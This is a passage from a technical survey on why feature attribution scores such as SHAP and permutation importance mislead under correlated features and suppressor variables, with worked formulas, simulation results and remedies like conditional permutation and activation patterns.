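Many of the false zeros above are scores for a single input, and averaging magnitudes over inputs removes some of them. In Létoffé and colleagues' table, feature 1 scores 0 at (1, 1) and (0, 1), but 2 at (1, 0) and −2 at (0, 0), so its average magnitude is 1, which would not lead a reader to discard it. Exclusive-or with a baseline of 0 likewise gives feature 1 a score of 0 at (1, 1) but 1 at (1, 0). Averaging does not help someone who reads the explanation of one decision, such as a rejected loan applicant.

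Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem implies that a feature the model depends on can score zero on the entire dataset only if some combinations of feature values are missing from the data. Real data usually have such gaps, but the model must also behave inside them in a way that keeps the score at zero. This is much less likely to happen by accident, but it can be done on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Slack and colleagues had already used a model's behaviour outside the data to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

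Scores can be badly wrong without being exactly zero, however. Replace the 4 in the four-point example with any number $c$, so that $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(1 - cx_2^2)$. Every value of $c$ gives the same outputs on the data, so training error cannot distinguish between them. At (1, 0) the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = 1 - \frac{c}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{c}{4}.$$

Only $c = 4$ hides feature 1 completely, but feature 1 ranks below feature 2 for any $c$ between 2 and 6. The value of $c$ in a trained model depends on the model class and the training algorithm, which the proofs do not cover. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out help from structure in the training data or the learning algorithm. They saw little sign of such help in their own networks, but they tested only eight datasets and two tasks. Raskutti and colleagues, writing about a causal version of the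 Shapley value, say that nobody seems to have established how often cancellation occurs in practice.

If two features are strongly correlated and play equivalent roles, ordinary training can easily produce a model that relies mostly on one of them with one random seed and mostly on the other with a different seed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order, all at once. A ranking that reflects both models has to reverse the order of the two features between them. A method can avoid this conflict by averaging over many models and reporting a tie.

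Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, offer a way to check whether a dataset is at risk. They prove that conditional SHAP can answer every question about a class of models if and only if the models have no feature interactions. They count redundancy between features as an interaction, as well as joint effects like exclusive-or. The result must be about the scores at all inputs taken together, because the two models that share a score of 1 in the example for Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem have one feature each and no interactions.

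The check is to train an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions of single features, and compare its accuracy with that of the original. On hourly demand for shared bicycles, a neural network had a normalised squared error of 6.6% and an additive model 17.4%. The gap comes largely from the hour of the day, whose effect differs between working days and weekends. Adding a few interactions to the additive model lowered its error to 6.2%. The network correctly predicted which tree species covers a plot of land 80.4% of the time, and the additive model 72.4%. The difference was largest for photographs of 200 bird species, where the network was right 65.0% of the time and an additive model that summed contributions from separate patches of the image was right 33.2% of the time.

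A large gap shows that interactions matter for accuracy, so a single score per feature must leave something out, but it does not show which scores are misleading. Scores can also mislead when the gap is small. In the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, an additive model predicts perfectly, yet conditional SHAP gives half the credit to a column that model A ignores. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's theorems. When features are correlated, some additive models contain interactions by their definition, and a small gap does not rule those out.

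## Experiments on permutation importance with correlated features

Most of the misleading scores so far came from functions that researchers designed to mislead. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of *Please Stop Permuting Features*, trained ordinary models on simulated data and checked whether permutation importance recovered a known ranking. Their target is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise:

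$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so all ten have the same variance. For the true function, permutation importance then depends only on the size of the coefficient, whatever the correlations. The correct ranking is $x_{10}$, $x_9$, then $x_1$ through $x_5$ tied, then $x_8$, $x_7$ and the irrelevant $x_6$. One version of the experiment uses independent features, and the other gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of about 0.9.

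In each of 50 repeats, Hooker and colleagues generated 2,000 rows, fitted three models and shuffled the columns of the training data one at a time. The models were a linear regression, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a random forest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the data by testing one feature at a time, such as whether $x_3$ is below 0.4, and predicts a row's outcome as the average for the training rows in the same final group, or leaf.

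With independent features, all three models gave the correct ranking. With correlated features, only the linear regression did. The forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. Large errors therefore occurred only when a flexible model was used with correlated features.

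More data reduced the inflation in rank but did not always remove it. Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000 rows. Weak correlation inflated the pair's rank only in small samples. With strong correlation, the inflation shrank as the sample grew but never disappeared. The pair's average rank, counting up from the least important feature, stayed at 5 or above, when a tie with $x_8$ should have put it at 4.

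These errors matter to anyone who selects features by repeatedly dropping the lowest-ranked one and refitting. Hooker and colleagues warn that this procedure can keep several near-duplicates and discard more predictive features.

### How extrapolation becomes importance

A smaller experiment shows where the extra importance comes from. In it, $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant, but the two features again have a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and colleagues fitted forests to 200 rows and repeated this 100 times. On a plot of $x_2$ against $x_1$, the rows form a narrow band along the diagonal, because the two features are usually both low or both high.

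If shuffling replaces the $x_2$ of a row at (0.9, 0.85) with 0.1, the new point (0.9, 0.1) lies in a corner of the square with no training rows nearby. Every leaf of a tree is a rectangle containing some training rows, so the leaf covering this point must extend to the band. In some trees it extends upwards to rows where both features are high and $y$ is near 0.9. In others it extends left to rows where both are low and $y$ is near 0.1.

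The forest averages these answers. If a third of the trees have leaves of the second kind, the forest predicts about 0.63. The true value is still 0.9, because $x_2$ has no effect, so the squared error rises from almost zero to about 0.07. Permutation importance counts that rise as the importance of $x_2$, although the error occurs because the forest is predicting where it had no training data. Trees split on $x_2$ because, within the band, it predicts $y$ nearly as well as $x_1$ does.

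Neural networks have no leaves, so they make a different kind of error. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same kind of data and found that predictions varied much more between networks outside the band than inside it. This variation also adds to the error after shuffling. In real datasets, some of the shuffled rows are impossible. If a medical dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column will record some men as pregnant.

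This mechanism explains why an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both do in the ten-feature simulation, where each has its own effect. Hooker and colleagues add that trees split on these two features more often because together they carry a stronger signal. In that simulation, $y$ rises by about 1.9 on average for each unit increase in $x_1$, because $x_2$ tends to rise too. For a tree's first split, $x_1$ is therefore more useful than $x_{10}$, whose coefficient is 1.5.

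A common way of scoring forests can inflate the result further. It computes importance for each tree separately, on the rows left out of that tree's training sample, and averages over the trees. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-copies with a coefficient of 1 each, and half of the trees predict $2x_1$ while the other half predict $2x_2$. The forest then correctly predicts $x_1 + x_2$, and its permutation importance for $x_1$ is twice the variance of $x_1$. When the trees are scored separately, the importance of $x_1$ is eight times the variance for the first half and zero for the second, so the average is four times the variance, double the forest's own score.

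*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) provides more direct evidence that extrapolation is the cause. Zhu and Apley generated 10,000 rows with four features, two of which, $x_2$ and $x_3$, had a correlation of 0.9. By their definition of importance, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should score about the same and $x_3$ should score lower. A neural network and a random forest predicted equally well on ordinary data, with an $R^2$ of about 0.97. The square roots of the network's permutation importances were 2.31, 2.32 and 1.58, which matches the expected pattern. The forest's were 2.29, 1.87 and 2.01, which wrongly ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$. On new data with independent features, which included combinations missing from the training data, the forest was much less accurate than the network.

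Hooker and colleagues call the forest's score for an irrelevant feature biased because they want to learn about the relationship in the data. For someone auditing the fitted forest, the score is correct because the forest's output changes with $x_2$ at (0.9, 0.1), though such inputs may never occur.

### Earlier findings on random forests

Researchers in bioinformatics met these problems years earlier, because they often use random forests to choose among thousands of correlated genes or genetic markers. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) gives two reasons why correlated features get higher importance scores. Trees tend to select them, and shuffling a column without regard to the others raises their scores further.

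Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, examined how correlation affects the features that trees split on, using twelve features. Four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and five zeros. The fourth correlated feature has no effect of its own, but its correlation with the outcome was 0.79 because it moves with three features that do have effects. The independent features with coefficients of −5 had correlations with the outcome of only −0.36. A tree's first split compares features one at a time, so the fourth feature looks like a better choice than these independent features.

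As expected, the fourth feature scored higher than the independent features with zero coefficients. The inflation was largest when the algorithm considered only one randomly chosen feature at each split. When it considered eight, it had to choose between correlated features, and the scores came closer to the coefficients.

When Nicodemus and colleagues set every coefficient to zero, the correlated features scored only about 0.014 too high, which they considered negligible. But a small bias can matter when software uses the scores to select features. Boruta, a popular tool for this, compares each feature's score with the scores of shuffled copies. It shuffles each copy separately, which destroys the correlations between the copies, so they do not share the bias of the originals. *ShadowVIMP* reports that in a version of the same simulation, Boruta wrongly selected uninformative correlated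 features up to 37% of the time.

Forests can also favour features that take many different values. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated 120 rows with a yes/no outcome and five uninformative features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Gini importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits improve the separation of the classes during training, strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. A feature with 20 unordered categories has many more chances to fit noise than a yes/no feature, because it can divide the rows into two groups in 524,287 ways rather than one.

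Permutation importance did not have this bias on average, since its mean over 1,000 runs was close to zero for all five features. But it varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so a single analysis could easily score that feature far too high or far too low. Strobl and colleagues recommended trees that choose splits without this bias, each grown on a subsample drawn without replacement. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) later introduced a fast correction for Gini importance.

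### An accurate forest with no important features

Correlation can also make every score too low. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example in scikit-learn's documentation, trains a random forest to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign. The forest classifies 97% of the test cases correctly, yet no single feature seems to matter. Shuffling any one column of the training data lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012, and on the test data the changes look like chance.

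The explanation is that many of the columns measure similar things. A forest spreads its splits over them, so when one column becomes useless the others still point to the right answer. The formula for linear models shows how quickly scores can fall. If $k$ identical columns share a total coefficient of $\beta$ equally, each has a coefficient of $\beta/k$, and its permutation importance is

$$2\Big(\frac{\beta}{k}\Big)^2 \mathrm{Var}(x).$$

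With ten copies, each column scores one hundredth of what a single column would score alone. Using accuracy as the performance measure probably adds to the effect, since accuracy changes only when a predicted class changes.

This result is compatible with the inflated scores in the ten-feature simulation. Those scores were compared with the score of an independent feature with the same coefficient, while the scores here are compared with the accuracy of the whole model. A correlated feature can score above such an independent feature and still score far below the loss from removing all the columns that carry its information.

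*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites a similar case from Bradley Efron's work on gene activity in prostate cancer, in which individual genes can score low because different combinations of genes support the prediction.

The scikit-learn example deals with the problem by grouping features into clusters based on their pairwise rank correlations. It then keeps one feature from each cluster and trains a new forest, which again reaches 97% accuracy. Shuffling a column now removes information that the forest cannot get elsewhere, so the scores become informative again. However, they describe a different model, and each score applies to a whole cluster. A high score for the retained feature is not evidence that it is better than the discarded ones.

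An analyst who has to explain the original model can leave it unchanged and shuffle the features in each correlated cluster together. This keeps the combinations of values within a cluster realistic, but it still breaks any correlation between the cluster and the other features.

Both approaches depend on finding the right groups. In the scikit-learn example, the developers chose the cluster cut-off by eye. Correlations between pairs can also miss substitutes. If one feature is the sum of ten others, the ten together determine it even though each has only a modest correlation with it. Du and colleagues discuss a pair in which $x_1 = x_2^2$ and $x_2$ is symmetric around zero. Their correlation is zero, so clustering would put them in separate groups, but $x_2$ determines $x_1$. If $y$ depends only on $x_1$, both features get a drop-and-refit score of zero with ideal models.

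### Three remedies on the same data

Hooker and colleagues repeated their ten-feature simulation with conditional permutation, drop-and-refit and permute-and-relearn, using 10 datasets of 200 rows each. They also tested a fourth method, which replaces a feature's column with values sampled conditional on the other features and then trains a new model. All four methods gave almost the same ranking for linear regressions, random forests and neural networks. None of them tests a model far from its training data, so extrapolation errors don't inflate any feature's score.

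All four also lowered the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the correlation rose. When $x_2$ is known, only about 20% of the variance of $x_1$ remains, so with a perfect model the score of $x_1$ would fall to about 20% of its value without the correlation. An independent feature with a coefficient of 0.45 would score the same. That places $x_1$ and $x_2$ below $x_7$, whose coefficient is 0.5, and above only the irrelevant $x_6$.

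Removing both features and refitting gives the pair a higher score than any other feature in the model. The sum of the two features has nearly 3.8 times the variance of a single feature, so the pair scores as much as one independent feature with a coefficient of 1.94. Their separate scores add up to barely a tenth of this. Hooker and colleagues consider removing pairs jointly and refitting the most reliable check they know for this kind of compensation.

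In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann used four features with equal effects and raised the correlation between two of them in steps from 0 to 0.99. For a random forest, the permutation importance of the correlated pair rose until the two features ranked in the top two places on average, while their drop-and-refit importance fell until leaving either one out made almost no difference. For a support vector machine, another flexible model, the pair's drop-and-refit importance became hard to distinguish from that of a column of random numbers.

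The remedies also disagree with permutation importance on real data. In a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, Hooker and colleagues found that temperature ranked high under permutation importance and low under permute-and-relearn. Nobody knows the correct ranking for these data, but the choice of method could determine whether an analyst keeps temperature or year.

Permute-and-relearn can produce too many false positives when researchers use it to test whether features matter at all. Hooker and colleagues added noise features to the ten original ones. Each noise feature had a correlation of 0.7 with one of the originals but carried no further information about $y$. Such features should come out significant in about 5% of tests at the 5% level. With permute-and-relearn, they did so much more often in many settings, especially when there were many noise features. Shuffling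 them breaks their correlation with the original features, and that alone can change how well the new model predicts. Drawing replacement values that fit the other features kept the rate near 5%. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend both drawing realistic replacements and training a new model.

The researchers could easily draw realistic replacements in these simulations because they knew the exact distribution of the features. In practice, analysts have to estimate it. The version of conditional importance that Strobl and colleagues built for random forests shuffles a feature only among rows that fall on the same side of the trees' splits on the other features. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, note that a threshold in this algorithm controls how strictly it takes the other features into account, so two analysts who both report conditional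 importance may have measured different things.

### Whether a replaceable feature should score low

The remedies remove one bias, but critics object that they also make important features look unimportant. Zhu and Apley consider a linear model in which two features have a correlation of $\rho$. With variance 1 and coefficient $\beta_j$, the conditional permutation importance of either feature is

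$$2\beta_j^2(1-\rho^2),$$

which approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1. At a correlation of 0.9, a feature with a coefficient of 1 scores below an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5. Zhu and Apley consider this as serious a fault as extrapolation, because changing the first feature by one unit changes the model's output twice as much.

Their alternative uses accumulated local effects. It divides the range of a feature into short intervals, moves each row's value from one end of its interval to the other while leaving the rest of the row unchanged, and records the change in the prediction. Averaging these changes within each interval and adding them up across intervals traces a curve:

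$$g_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\,X_j = z\right]dz.$$

The feature's importance is the variance of this curve over the data. Another version follows separate paths through the data to capture interactions. Because each step is short, the model hardly has to extrapolate. The method also doesn't require retraining the model or estimating the features' distribution.

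In one test, Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks on separate samples of 200 rows, in which two almost identical features made similar contributions to the target. Relative to their averages, permutation importance and marginal SHAP varied two to four times as much between networks as the new scores did. The most unequal pair of scores for the two features was 0.69 and 0.005 with SHAP, and 0.20 and 0.38 with the new method. These tests support the new method over permutation importance and SHAP, but Zhu and Apley did not test conditional permutation because they had already rejected it on principle.

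Du and colleagues object to using conditional measures to describe where the predictive signal is, but not to using them to select features. To describe the signal, they propose disentangled importance, which first converts the features into independent variables and scores those. It then passes the scores back to the original features according to how strongly each feature varies with each independent variable. The result depends on how the features are converted, so Du and colleagues describe their method as a family of measures.

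The table compares the methods for two exact linear functions. The features are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The permutation scores are halved so that an independent feature with a coefficient of 1 scores 1 in every row. The last row uses the classical linear-model formula that disentangled importance extends.

| Score | $y = x_1 + x_2$: $x_1$, $x_2$ | $y = x_1$: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
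|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (halved) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional permutation (halved), drop-and-refit | 0.19, 0.19 | 0.19, 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 1.9, 1.9 | 0.6, 0.4 |

Permutation importance does well here only because the functions are exact and make no errors outside the data. Conditional permutation and disentangled importance give scores for $x_1 + x_2$ that differ by a factor of ten. Neither score has any estimation error, so more data could not settle which is right. In the second function, disentangled importance gives 0.4 to a feature that the function does not use, because that feature carries much of the same signal as a feature it does use.

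A low score for a replaceable feature is still useful for deciding what to measure. In *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning*, Wolock, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) study which information helps to predict HIV infection among participants in vaccine trials. They define the importance of a group of features as the loss in the best achievable predictive performance when the group is left out. They can also exclude other features first, for example to measure how much a laboratory test would improve prediction if a questionnaire were not available.

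A geneticist may instead want correlated markers to score high. Nicodemus and colleagues note that high scores for a cluster of these markers can help locate the variant that affects a disease, even if most of the markers have no effect themselves. Conditional permutation could remove the same cluster from the ranking. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* describes high scores for such features as "not outright wrong", though they may surprise readers used to regression coefficients.

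Zhu and Apley's strongest argument for their own measure is that correlations can change. If two features moved together in the training data but someone can later control them separately, each feature's own effect on the model's output matters. But when features are nearly identical, the data barely determine those separate effects. In the earlier example of an exact copy, a model with weights 3 and −2 makes the same predictions on real data as a model with weights ½ and ½. Accumulated local effects give the features scores of 9 and 4 in the first model and ¼ each in the second, while conditional permutation gives both features zero in both models.

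## Test data in which a feature helps the model but does not predict the target

Correlated features can share noise instead of information about the target. Suppose one electrode on the scalp records a brain signal $s$ plus interference $d$ from the heartbeat, and a second electrode records only the interference. The target is the signal:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s.$$

The signal and the interference are independent, so $x_2$ by itself tells us nothing about $y$. But subtracting it from $x_1$ recovers the target exactly:

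$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The best predictor therefore gives $x_2$, a suppressor variable, a weight of −1, which is as large in magnitude as the weight of $x_1$.

Removing $x_2$ makes the prediction worse. Let $s$ and $d$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If we keep the model and set $x_2$ to 0, the prediction becomes $s + d$ and the expected squared error rises from 0 to 1, no better than always predicting the mean. If we train a new model on $x_1$ alone, its best prediction is $x_1/2$, with an error of 0.5. If the interference $d$ has variance 9 instead, the error after retraining is 0.9.

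The scores below follow from the definitions, with both variances equal to 1.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 2 | 1 |
| Drop-and-refit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

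In conditional SHAP, $x_2$ gets no credit when it is added first, because knowing it alone does not change the expected output. All its credit comes from the order in which $x_1$ is added first.

### From brain recordings to test images

The example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which warns neuroscientists against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. In another of the paper's examples, the suppressor gets twice the weight of the informative feature, although its correlation with the class label is 0.04 and the informative feature's is 0.83. The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92.

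That weight is large partly because the suppressor has a small scale. If we rescale their classifier to fit the labels by least squares, permutation importance is 2.06 for the informative feature and 0.38 for the suppressor.

Their remedy for linear models, the activation pattern, replaces each weight with a quantity proportional to the covariance between the feature and the model's output. It gives the suppressor a score of 0, as the last row of the table shows.

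*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) turned the example into a benchmark of 8 × 8-pixel images. A signal that depends on the class appears in the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise covers the whole image. Pixels in the right half have no association with the class, so any importance assigned to them counts as a false positive.

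The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Guessing would give 0.5. Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through a network layer by layer, did moderately well. Activation patterns and three related methods came close to 1 when the signal was strong.

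Permutation importance and LRP gave the upper-right corner, which contains only the distractor, much more importance than the lower-left corner, which contains only the signal. A classifier needs the upper-right corner to remove the distractor from the upper-left one, so these scores may describe the classifier well even though they count as errors in the benchmark. A weakness of the best-scoring methods was that their maps for single images barely resembled those images and closely matched the maps for the whole dataset.

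### How the scores depend on the correlation

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a classifier with two features. The target $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2,$$

where the two noise terms are normally distributed and have a correlation of $c$. If both have variance 1, the weights of the best linear classifier are in the ratio $1 : -c$. Setting the first weight to 1 simplifies the suppressor's scores:

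| Method | Score of the suppressor $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, LIME (up to a constant) | $-c$ |
| Marginal SHAP, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline | $-c\,x_2$ |
| Rise in squared error when its weight becomes 0 | $c^2$ |
| Permutation importance | $2c^2$ |
| Activation pattern, FIRM | 0 |

FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with one feature's value when the other features take values that realistically occur with that value.

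When the correlation $c$ is 0, the features share no noise to cancel, and every score for the suppressor is 0. Its permutation importance is 0.18 at $c = 0.3$ and 1.62 at $c = 0.9$. The informative feature's permutation importance is $2 + 2c^2$, so it always ranks first on this measure. Ranking by weight can reverse the order, because with a correlation of −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's.

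Conditional SHAP also gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever $c \neq 0$, and that score also depends on the value of $x_1$. Taking correlations into account is therefore not enough to give a suppressor a score of zero. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision, change the suppressor too. One version of the Shapley value gives the suppressor a score of zero by dividing the model's $R^2$ among the features according to each feature's weight and its correlation with the target.

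### Non-linear models and photographs

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, added a suppressor to an exclusive-or problem. With independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and noise $d$, the data are

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \quad x_2 = s_2 - d, \quad x_3 = d, \quad y = \operatorname{sign}(s_1 s_2).$$

The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, because the noise cancels in both brackets. The gradients of this product are $s_2$ for $x_1$, $s_1$ for $x_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$ for $x_3$. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, their magnitudes are 1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor, $x_3$, gets the largest score. LIME and KernelSHAP also gave $x_3$ substantial importance in simulations.

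The researchers' own method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model near the input with a linear function. It then scores each feature by its covariance with that function's output across nearby training examples. In this problem, the suppressor's covariance is zero if the neighbourhood is wide enough to preserve the correlations in the data.

They also tested PatternLocal on 64 × 64 images with planted shapes, using networks with at least 90% accuracy. It clearly beat the other attribution methods when the class depended on the signs of two shapes together, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But when the shapes moved against a background of correlated noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters do not use the model, so a method can do well on this benchmark without revealing anything about what the network computes. The filters failed on the example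 brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used photographs of cats and dogs to test whether attributions reveal what a network has learned about a watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In a second, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. They compared attributions for the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

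The networks had learned different things. The table shows the percentage of random dog-cat pairs in which each kind of network gave the dog the higher "dog" score.

| Watermark in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
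| Never | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The first kind of network relied on the watermark, and the second did not. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area of a marked photograph about twice the average importance for every kind of network. The presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

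Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much an area stands out. They reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, and networks performed about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP based on gradients) and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. This is plausible for Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because the factor $x_j - x'_j$ in its formula is larger for bright pixels under the usual encoding and for dark pixels under the reversed one.

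Some of the high scores may have been right about the network. A network trained with the watermark on half of each class may use the watermark's pixels as a suppressor, to subtract the watermark. The networks trained without the watermark also performed worse when it appeared mostly on dogs, so it did affect their outputs. But the scores would be very little help in finding out which network had learned the shortcut.

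### Whether a suppressor counts as important

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that a nonzero score should imply a statistical association between the feature and the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They argue from how people use the scores. A doctor checking a diagnosis and a scientist looking for risk factors both treat a high score as evidence about the disease. They also complain that most methods lack a formal statement of the question they answer. For example, the paper that introduced LIME did not define which features were correct to highlight, so the algorithm became its own standard of correctness.

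The opposing view is that an attribution describes the model, and the model $x_1 - x_2$ uses $x_2$. On this view, a high score for $x_2$ is correct, and the mistake is to read it as a fact about the world. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most methods are designed to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs may need that information. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise base PatternLocal on the model's output because using the true labels would explain the task instead of the model.

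The effect of removing the feature supports the second view, at least as a claim about the model. In the worked example, a developer who deleted $x_2$ because its activation pattern was 0 would raise the error from 0 to 0.5, even after retraining. Haufe and colleagues object that removal tests make methods look faithful for highlighting suppressors, so the tests have the same flaw as the methods. That objection is fair if the tests are meant to establish association with the target, but removing the feature still makes the model less accurate.

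A rule that considers one feature at a time also excludes too much. In the exclusive-or problem, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of the target, so the rule would require a score of zero for them as well as for the suppressor, even though the target depends on both together.

Removal also misses how the model responds to a change in the heartbeat interference, because it changes $x_2$ but not $x_1$. If the interference increases by 1, both electrodes record the increase and the model's output stays the same. Because the output is statistically independent of $x_2$, Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

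### Suppressors mistaken for biomarkers and causes

In an example from the 8 × 8 image benchmark paper, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between them. A good model uses sex to correct the marker level. A clinician who sees a high score for sex could wrongly conclude that sex is associated with the disease, or even causes it.

Acting on the score could make the model less fair. Suppose a hospital deletes sex from the model because it is a protected attribute. In the worked example, where $d$ stands for the difference between the sexes, the original prediction $x_1 - x_2$ is independent of $d$, so it satisfies demographic parity. The best prediction without $x_2$ is $x_1/2$, which violates demographic parity because it has a correlation of 0.71 with $d$.

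The danger is greater when someone intervenes on the feature. Lowering the value of a patient's suppressor feature could change a model's prediction without changing the disease. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut, and who might remove healthy tissue and miss the region that matters. Both cases are hypothetical.

An analyst could look for suppressors by finding features that have no association with the target but whose removal raises the error. However, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the exclusive-or problem also fit this description. Real suppressors may also carry a little of the signal, so their association with the target need not be exactly zero. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that identifying and correcting such misleading scores requires knowing what causes what in the data. They propose a version of the Shapley value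 that uses this knowledge, and report that it removes or reverses some of the associations suggested by the ordinary version.

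## Removing features from a trained model without retraining it

With a real model, unlike in a simulation, nobody knows in advance which scores are right. Researchers therefore often check scores by ablation. They remove the highest-scoring features, without retraining the model, and measure how its output changes. The aim is to test faithfulness, or how well the scores reflect what the model computes.

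### Testing the order of the scores

The researcher ranks the features of one input by score. They replace the top feature, or the top few per cent of pixels, with a value that stands for absence, and record the model's output for the class it originally predicted. They repeat this with the next features until all are replaced. Plotting the output against the share of features removed gives a deletion curve, which falls quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion curve starts from the fully replaced input and restores features from the top of the ranking, so it rises quickly if the ranking is good. Researchers usually summarise either curve by the area under it (AUC), which is its average height. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps for each curve and plots the probability of the target class for a photograph.

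Write $s(x)$ for the output, $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input without the features in $S$, and $S_k$ for the features removed by step $k$. Over $K$ steps,

$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \mathrm{AOPC} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S_k})\big].$$

AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in output as features are removed. This drop and the average output that remains add up to $s(x)$, so the two measures always rank attribution methods identically if they use the same steps and replacement value.

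Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test one selected set of features, $R$, such as the words that supposedly explain a classification. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*,

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R),$$

where $x_R$ keeps only the features in $R$. A good selection has a high comprehensiveness, because the output falls without it, and a low sufficiency score, because the output hardly falls when nothing else remains. The OR function at (1, 1), with 0 for an absent feature, shows how the two can conflict. Either feature alone has a sufficiency score of 0, the best possible, and a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible. Both results are correct, since each feature is enough by itself and neither is necessary.

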